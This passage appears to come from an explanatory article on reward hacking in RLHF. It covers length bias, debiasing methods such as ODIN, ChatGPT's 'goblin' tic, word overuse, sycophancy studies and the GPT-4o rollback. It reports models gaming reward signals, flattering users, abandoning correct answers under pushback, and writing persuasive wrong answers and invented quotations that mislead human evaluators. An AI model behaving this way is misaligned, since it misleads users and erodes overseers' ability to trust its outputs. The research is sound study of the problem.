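where *r̄* is the group's average score and *s* its standard deviation. Here they are 1.0 and 0.5. The average length is 110 tokens, with a standard deviation of 35.

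| Length (tokens) | Score | Normalized advantage | Length minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −50 | 50 |
| 80 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −30 | 24 |
| 90 | 1.3 | +0.6 | −20 | −12 |
| 100 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −10 | 12 |
| 110 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.6 | −0.8 | +10 | −8 |
| 140 | 1.3 | +0.6 | +30 | 18 |
| 180 | 1.8 | +1.6 | +70 | 112 |

Length and score are loosely related. The 90-token answer scores higher than the 120-token one, and the correlation is 0.70, about what Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT.

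Now give the policy one extra parameter, θ, that multiplies the probability of every answer by e^{θ × length} and then rescales. Raising θ a little makes long answers a little more likely. The derivative of log π with respect to θ is the answer's length minus the average length, so the policy gradient for θ is the average of the last column:

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell) = \frac{196}{8} = 24.5 = 0.70 \times 35$$

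With normalized advantages, this gradient always equals the standard deviation of length times the correlation between length and score. It is positive here, so the update makes answers longer. A real policy has no separate length parameter, but the probability of ending the answer after each sentence works much like one.

By the same formula, the gradient for any feature of an answer is the feature's correlation with the score times its spread among the sampled answers. For an adversarial string, let the feature be 1 if the answer is that string and 0 otherwise. All eight answers have the value 0, so the spread and the gradient are both exactly zero, whatever the string would score.

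Sampling the imaginary 100-point string from the earlier sections once would do little. In a group of eight, no normalized advantage can exceed √7, or 2.65, however extreme the score, so the string would count for only about 1.7 times as much as the 180-token answer in the table. If each update multiplied an answer's probability by e^{0.2*A*}, one draw would make the string 1.7 times as likely. Its probability starts at one in 10^500, so it would need more than 2,000 such draws to become common, and even a second is practically impossible.

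The effect on length, by contrast, adds up across prompts. In a single group of eight answers, a feature unrelated to the score will still show a chance correlation of around ±0.38. Averaged over 64 prompts, these chance correlations shrink to around ±0.05, while the length correlation stays at 0.70 if it holds across prompts. Length doesn't have to be the most valuable feature, as long as it varies in nearly every group and correlates with the score in the same direction each time.

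Small increases in length also add little KL. If lengths follow a bell curve, shifting the average by *s* standard deviations with θ adds *s*²/2 nats. In the example, each extra token is worth about 0.01 points on average. Five extra tokens bring 0.05 points and add 0.01 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.001 points. The gain is proportional to the shift and the penalty to its square, so some lengthening increases the reward after the penalty at any β. The best shift at β = 0.1 is 3.5 standard deviations, about 122 tokens, which adds 6.1 nats. This assumes the trend continues that far, and a length limit would stop it sooner. The Starling string in the previous section required 1,340 nats.

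Finally, the average score rises with every step as answers lengthen from 110 to 232 tokens, whereas partial versions of a string that scores well only when complete bring no such gain.

### Attempts to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues first tried to limit length by changing PPO. They tripled β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.12, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and replaced very long answers in the batch with others. On WebGPT, answers averaged 120 tokens with the tripled β, instead of 230. But in every run that trained successfully, on every task, answers were still longer than before PPO, and scores were lower than with standard PPO. Several runs with a length penalty or without the long answers failed to improve the score at all. Shen and colleagues also found that the KL penalty limits length. On a summarization task, their summaries averaged 51 tokens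 with β = 0.05 and 220 with β = 0.

Changing the reward model's training data worked better on some tasks, but no method helped on all three. One method balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the fine-tuned model, 148 tokens against 203, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons, although the reward model's accuracy had fallen from 70% to 62%. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT balancing left the reward model's accuracy close to chance. Another method added pairs in which an answer to the question is preferred to an answer to a different question. This reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without loss of accuracy, and the resulting policies won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with standard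 PPO.

These runs also test the account in the toy example. The paper has results for 11 policies trained with original or altered reward models. For 10 of them, the reward model's scores correlated positively with length, and answers grew longer. For the other, the balanced Stack run, the correlation was negative and answers grew shorter. Another reward model, trained for harmlessness, had a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO against it didn't lengthen answers, although they "started to look strange eventually". The sign of the correlation predicts the change in length better than its size does. On RLCD, the longest answers came from the reward model with the lowest correlation.

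### ODIN, a reward model with two outputs

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to isolate the length signal inside the reward model and then throw it away. Their reward model's last layer outputs two numbers, a quality score *r^Q* and a length score *r^L*. The preference loss applies to the sum of the two, so together they must predict people's choices. Two further terms separate them:

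$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r^Q + r^L) + \lambda_L\Big(|\rho(r^Q,\ell)| - \rho(r^L,\ell)\Big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

Here ρ is the correlation with the number of tokens ℓ, computed over a training batch, and *W_Q* and *W_L* are the final-layer weights behind the two scores. The middle term encourages the length score to correlate with length and the quality score not to. The last term keeps the two sets of weights perpendicular. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward is *r^Q* alone.

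The team trained ODIN on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, an open collection of human-written and human-rated conversations. People had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.451 with length, while ODIN's quality score had a correlation of −0.03. ODIN was almost as accurate as the ordinary model, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

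Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal length because their GPT-4 judge might favor long answers. They ran many training configurations and plotted how well the best policy at each average length did against the starting model. Above 210 tokens, ODIN's policies did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary training could also use reward clipping, length penalties and more computing time. Eight college students who compared answers of matched length also preferred ODIN's.

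ODIN improves on the ordinary reward model, but by less than the drop from 0.451 to −0.03 suggests. On pairs where people chose the longer answer, the ordinary model was right 86.8% of the time and ODIN 82.4%. On pairs where people chose the shorter one, the ordinary model was right 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%, so ODIN was still wrong more often than right. People chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, and these figures together imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%.

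The reason may be that ODIN computes its correlation over batches that mix answers to different prompts, whereas the policy gradient depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a length correction that removes the bias on average over all prompts may not necessarily remove it among competing answers to one prompt.

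### Length and formatting in current reward models

Newer reward models don't all favor length. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on grade-school math problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). A model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. All five had a significant bias, but in different directions. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, chose at chance when the correct answer was concise and favored the correct answer when it was padded. Several recent models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

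In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied formatting as well as length. They used a language model to rewrite answers, changing one feature and keeping the rest roughly the same. They then compared the choices of seven evaluators (four reward models and three LLM judges) with the majority vote of three people. The evaluators chose the version with a list over plain prose 89.5% of the time, and the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

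In the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list. A reward model that learned only this would score answers with lists 0.64 points higher and so pick them every time, exaggerating people's preference as it does with length. But the preference for lists is not clearly a mistake. On the rewritten pairs, people preferred lists about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed in only about 13% of cases, compared with over 50% for needless jargon and for vague answers.

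Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which a biased rewrite loses to the answer people had chosen. For length, disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 percentage points. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because a model that had favored lists as much as people do now favored them less.

Researchers were still working on these biases in 2026. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets four: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A policy can change any of these counts without writing an ungrammatical sentence. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real users' votes. In each pair, the user chose the shorter answer, and the rejected one is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting.

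### What policies exploit once length is penalized

In one experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, one of those Fein and colleagues had tested. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, using λ values of 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA fell. With λ = 0, neither confidence nor accuracy moved from its starting level, so the penalty caused the change.

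Fein and colleagues' tests suggest why confidence was the next thing to change. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was the hedged one, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty lowers the reward for hedging further. At λ = 8, ten tokens of hedging lose 0.8 points, on top of any reduction in the reward model's score for doubt. Dropping the hedge is also a small change that turns up in ordinary samples.

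Accuracy may instead have fallen because short answers leave less room to work things out, but that would not explain the greater confidence. Either way, when longer answers stopped raising the reward, the policy moved to another readable feature that the reward model overrates, not to gibberish. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was unchanged.

How often this happens is unknown. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Most of these methods are evaluated on a fixed set of answers, where the correction is guaranteed to remove the targeted bias. They prove that no test on fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful substitution, even if the test includes the true quality of every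 answer. Researchers can tell the two apart by optimizing against the corrected reward, either by training a policy or by keeping the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, and then checking which other features of the answers have changed.

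## Goblins in ChatGPT: a rewarded word that spread

Some exploits, like length, affect a whole answer, but others can be as small as one word. In late 2025 ChatGPT began to put goblins into its metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". The first is ordinary, rather cute English, and the second is odd but clearly not random tokens.

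### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains why ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched the previous November, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was much bigger with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

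This time the team found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Choosing it added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) describing the model as a "playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

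The prompt could explain some whimsy, but not why goblins became more common from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected the training and compared answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

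OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, reprinted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

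### One word, but not gibberish

Changing "goblins" to "monsters" in the sentence about ovens would remove the exploit. Gradient-guided token search makes edits of this size, so the goblin is about as local as an adversarial token, but it is also fluent. "Token-level" describes how little text an exploit needs and "gibberish" describes how improbable the resulting text is, so an exploit can have either property without the other. Padded answers, which are long and readable, have neither. The end-of-text marker that Christian and colleagues found near the top of one reward model's ranking has both, since it is a single junk token.

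The word "goblins" is fluent after "filthy little", where a language model is likely to predict a noun for something small and unpleasant. The policy presumably occasionally produced the word before any reward favored it, especially under a prompt that asked for playful language, so the reward could amplify it.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so suppose that one Nerdy answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin. By the break-even rule with β = 0.1, the goblin needs a reward advantage of 0.69 points, a third of what a one-in-a-billion nonsense token needs. Sampling separates them far more sharply. In a run of two million answers, the policy would write about 2,000 goblins, and the chance that the nonsense token comes up even once would be about 1 in 500. For exploits this small, junk stays out mainly because the policy almost never tries it. (If the reward model overrated thousands of such tokens,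 the policy would have more chances to hit one.)

The goblins also lasted because people didn't mind them much. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" in an answer could be "harmless, even charming", and no evaluation score dropped to reveal the habit. Users would surely have reported random tokens at once, even in a small share of answers. Released products are therefore biased evidence about which exploits training finds. A developer would probably catch gibberish before launch, so the public would see mostly fluent exploits even if training produced both kinds.

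### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI doesn't identify the evaluator for the Nerdy reward. Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the responses, but OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", which could come from a reward model trained on people's choices or an LLM judge given a description of the personality. OpenAI also doesn't publish β or the KL divergence, so outsiders can't calculate the KL penalty for the goblins or tell whether there was one.

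The 76.2% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. It gives the share of datasets in which answers with creatures in them scored higher, not how much higher they scored. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so a reward that correctly measured playfulness, with no bonus for goblins, would still have scored them higher. In its own summary, OpenAI describes a reward for playful style and says that some of the rewarded examples happened to contain the tic, which fits this explanation.

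The policy gradient strengthens the word whether the reward model overrated "goblin" itself or rewarded only playfulness. In the first case, each answer containing the word scored slightly too high. In the second, every score may have been fair, and the problem is that the same joke recurs across thousands of conversations, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect. Replacing "goblin" with another noun and scoring the answer again would distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI reports no such test.

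Training seems to have taught GPT-5.5 a general habit of bringing in odd creatures, of which the word "goblin" was the easiest part to count. OpenAI's search of the model's fine-tuning data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters, it produced a drawing, shown in The Decoder, that looks more like a goblin.

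### How the word spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But mentions of goblins also rose during training in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion.

A simple mechanism would produce this pattern, though OpenAI doesn't test it. A language model computes a raw score for every token, exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. If training raises the score of "goblin" by 2 in every context, its probability grows about 7.4-fold wherever the word is rare. A probability of 1 in 1,000 under Nerdy becomes about 1 in 136, and one of 1 in 78,000 elsewhere becomes about 1 in 10,600, so the word is still about 78 times as common under Nerdy.

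Supervised fine-tuning was a second route by which the goblins spread. OpenAI reuses answers that its models wrote during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. Once goblins were common in those answers, the next model learned to produce them as part of a good answer. This step involves no reward or exploration, so the later growth in goblins isn't evidence of what reinforcement learning finds. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from each route.

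In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the fine-tuning route on its own, with goblins as one of their test cases. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "Goblin". Each run used one of 15 system prompts, and they then counted mentions of goblins under the others. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, the rate under the training prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

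The team found that, across four trained habits including the goblins, a habit stayed more confined when the model's internal state under the training prompt was further from its state with no system prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

The Playful Mentor result can be compatible with OpenAI's finding because the two teams measured different things. If the share of answers mentioning goblins had risen tenfold everywhere, from 1% to 10% in Nerdy and from 0.013% to 0.13% elsewhere, OpenAI would see equal relative growth. Zhao and colleagues would see a gap of almost 10 percentage points and call the habit narrow, and both descriptions would be correct. Because 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses are outside Nerdy, the 0.13% rate there would still account for about a third of all goblin mentions.

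Zhao and colleagues also greatly reduced the spread by adding a KL penalty on changes in the answers the model gave without a system prompt, while training continued under "You are a helpful assistant". Llama's goblin rate under the other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, and its rate under the training prompt stayed about the same, at 64.0%. A KL penalty can thus limit the spread of a fluent habit if it covers the contexts where the habit is unwanted. The usual penalty covers only the prompts used in training.

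### "Delve" and the evidence on human feedback

Outside researchers can't search OpenAI's reward signals as OpenAI could, so for other overused words they have had to work backward from the text. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. ChatGPT-3.5 overused 21 of these words when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

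They found no sign that the words were unusually common in the kind of text models learn from, or in any regional variety of English. For the chat version of Llama 2, which had been through fine-tuning and RLHF, ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones, while for the pretrained version the two were about equally predictable. But when 201 recruits in India chose between abstracts with and without the words, they showed no significant preference overall, and they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

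Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, in which the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the same 9,853 abstracts from the halfway point. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the pretrained model's text to 51.4 in the instruction-tuned model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Most of the change therefore came after pretraining, but that period includes several training stages. Juzek and Ward doubt that instruction tuning contributes to overuse, yet the goblins in OpenAI's fine-tuning data show that it can. Llama's human feedback stage used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or any sampling.

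To test human feedback more directly, researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts matched in content and length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that the tuned Llama favors, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% went to the abstract with more of these words.

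Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis, a regression, allows for differences between people and between items, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero when it should test against 50%. Its standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of 2.4 points over 50% is only about 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in eight.

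Even taken at face value, the 52.4% preference is small. It corresponds to a score gap of 0.096 points, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the favored abstract by 2.6. But "nuanced" became 84 times as common. A reward model can exaggerate a slight preference, as happens with length, but "nuanced" doesn't fit that explanation either, because raters chose the word-rich abstract less often when it contained "nuanced" (46.6%) than when it didn't (54.5%). Perhaps people had learned by then to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing.

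Later papers cite this work differently. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) credits Juzek and Ward with concluding that preference tuning is the most likely origin of such words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), on the "not X but Y" construction, suspects human feedback too but notes that Juzek and Ward left the question open. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also calls the mechanism unsettled. The more cautious readings are right, because people may slightly prefer some of these words but nobody has shown that these preferences caused the overuse.

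There is better evidence that reward models favor a particular phrase than that they favor single words. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. They took model answers containing the phrase, reversed it to "Y, not X", and scored both versions with five reward models. The goblin audit lacked this kind of controlled edit. Excluding ties, three of the reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, even where the contrast was unnecessary. A fourth favored the original more weakly, and the fifth favored the reversed version.

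Peng and colleagues also tracked the phrase across released versions of open models from different stages of training. It became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families, and again after DPO in the two families with a released DPO version. They stress that these comparisons are observational. Ten of the 12 open versions used the phrase no more than about half as often as people do, so the training that outsiders can inspect raises its frequency, but not close to the commercial models' rates.

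## Flattery and persuasive wrong answers: errors that human raters share

Human raters favor some exploits, such as answers that agree with their opinions and confident arguments that they have no time to check. A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would still overrate these answers, because the raters do. Raters don't prefer gibberish, so a reward model that scores it highly is making an error that its raters don't share.

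Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five chatbots had been trained with human feedback, so the team investigated whether the feedback was a cause.

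### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

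Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people chose, though not always the best. The effects were small, and no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to win, other things being equal. Because the regression adds up the effects of the features, it estimates the effect of agreement across all pairs, including the many where the user is right and agreeing is not an error.

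Even a 56% preference for agreement would matter after optimization. It corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of agreeing by 11. A model that agreed with mistaken users in 10% of its answers would then do so in 55%. The preference for truthful answers pulls the other way and would cancel this effect if it were equally strong.

To see which effect is stronger when the user is wrong, the team collected 266 common misconceptions. In each test, the user states a misconception and asks for a comment, and the reply either agrees persuasively, corrects the user briefly, or corrects the user and explains why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement above the brief correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement above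 the explained correction 45% of the time.

Five crowd workers without internet access also compared each persuasive reply that agreed with a misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so the agreeing reply didn't flatter them, but they sometimes couldn't tell which answer was true. Agreement can therefore win a comparison by pleasing someone who holds the misconception or by persuading someone who doesn't.

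The agreeable replies in this test were unusually good because the team had a model write 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Ordinary sycophantic answers would probably fool fewer people.

### From a slight bias to a habit

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the answers gave in less to the user's suggestions and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the poem mistakes became more common, as did feedback that was kinder to texts the user claimed to like. All these forms of sycophancy were present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

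Before the reward model scored each conversation, the team also added a short exchange at the start in which the user asks for truthful answers. Selecting answers with these scores gave consistently less sycophancy than selecting with the ordinary ones. The reward model could evidently penalize sycophantic agreement, but it did so less without the request for truthful answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes agreement more common. Let *p* be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with a mistaken user. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) among those answers, *m*₀ the same average among the answers that correct the user, and *Z* the average over all answers. (They write β for the inverse of the penalty weight that β stands for here.) Under the optimal policy, the share of agreeing answers is *p* *m*₁/*Z*,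 which is a change of

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{Z} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement increases whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, by an amount that depends on how often the reference model already agrees. Suppose agreeing answers all score 0.2 points higher than corrections, and β is 0.1. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 76% of the time. If the reference model knows the subject and agrees 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 0.7% of the time.

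Average scores don't determine whether optimization makes agreement more or less common, because the exponential gives extra weight to the very best answers. Suppose corrections score 0.1 points higher on average, but agreeing answers vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.3 against 0.1. If both follow bell curves, the optimal policy agrees less often than the reference model for any β above 0.4 and more often for any β below it. This could be one reason why choosing among 32 answers, a mild form of optimization, reduced a habit that reinforcement learning increased. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so this is only a guess.

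Shapira and colleagues stress that optimization amplifies a reward model's bias toward agreement but doesn't create it. They prove that the reward model will have this bias if labelers systematically prefer answers that agree with the user. In their experiments, reward models often favored agreement, and this caused behavior to drift toward it in every configuration they tried.

### Arguments that evaluators can't check

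Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In a reading comprehension task, the model saw a question about a long story with two possible answers, picked one and argued for it. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO against one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

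The other task was programming. The team had too few human judgments there to train a reward model, but a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs by writing a few simple tests. The policy therefore received a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. (Gibberish could never earn this reward, because a program has to run to pass a test.)

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers the model gave before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. The judges did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

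| Training | Rise in human approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their errors were. In the first row, readers did worse than chance on the trained version's answers.

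The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that sounded relevant, while the starting model's inventions were often nonsensical. The trained model also kept to one line of argument, while the starting model sometimes defended answer A and ended up at answer B. Programs written after training were harder to read and tended to pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even when the programs were wrong. These changes all made the text more coherent or more polished on the surface, unlike the output of a token search.

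However, the training setup had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models couldn't have recognized it either, because they never saw the story.

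Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both networks the full story and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with around 50% after training in the original setup. When they used the new model but kept the old truncation, accuracy stayed near chance. They had enough compute for only this one setting and didn't repeat the human study. Wen's team replied that they had withheld the information deliberately, since real supervisors can't check everything either.

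The evaluators' judgments still count as evidence because the evaluators could see the whole story, though only for three minutes. But the experiment shows what training does when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts, so it is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The policy learned to give correct answers when it could find the truth, and to argue better for its guesses when it couldn't.

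### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o is the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update that reached all users on April 25 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

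OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the primary signal deducts 0.5 points for a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds 1 point. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight and the primary signal has the rest, flattery lowers the reward by 0.2 points. At 40%, flattery raises the reward by 0.1 points, and the policy gradient starts to push the model toward flattery.

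OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI hasn't published the weights or an experiment that removes the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery more loosely to too much focus on short-term feedback.

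OpenAI's checks before launch failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The new version scored well on the company's standard test sets, and a small number of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style, and no test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and launched the update.

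Those trial users reacted much like the people whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had supplied the reward. Such a test can reveal that a reward model mispredicts its raters' preferences, but not that the raters prefer the wrong thing. The error became obvious only after two days of general use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

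So people did notice in the end, and a rating of one reply doesn't capture everything they think. A single compliment is pleasant, but a chatbot that praises every idea soon becomes irritating or worse. OpenAI also found the model validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Chandna and colleagues point out a further weakness of thumbs ratings when they distinguish feedback from users and feedback from hired annotators. The user giving the rating is the person being flattered, whereas an annotator usually judges somebody else's conversation.

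### Sycophancy since the rollback

Restoring the old GPT-4o removed one bad case, but sycophancy is common among models trained beyond pretraining. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at each available stage from pretraining to release. Pretrained models rarely dropped an answer they had given because the user objected, but every version that had been through further training did so to some degree.

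This places the change after pretraining, but it doesn't single out human feedback, because the later stages also include supervised fine-tuning. The study also found that when the objection named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is worse than the formula from Shapira and colleagues might suggest, since in that formula there is little to amplify when a model almost never yields. But the formula treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a tendency to yield on doubtful questions could carry over to ones where the model had the right answer.

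Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers labeled sycophantic. Sharma's crowd workers and Wen's evaluators chose between real answers, and a reward model learns mostly from such choices. But neither study asked whether anyone felt flattered, and counting how often a model changes its answer can't show whether raters reward the change.

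### What new labels correct

Gibberish and flattery respond differently when people label more answers. Starling's scores implied that labelers would prefer the gibberish string that Kwa and colleagues found to an average answer 93% of the time. Labelers would actually choose the average answer, and the loss on that comparison would be −log 0.07, or about 2.6, compared with 0.69 when the reward model scores both answers equally. Retraining on even a few such pairs would sharply lower the string's score.

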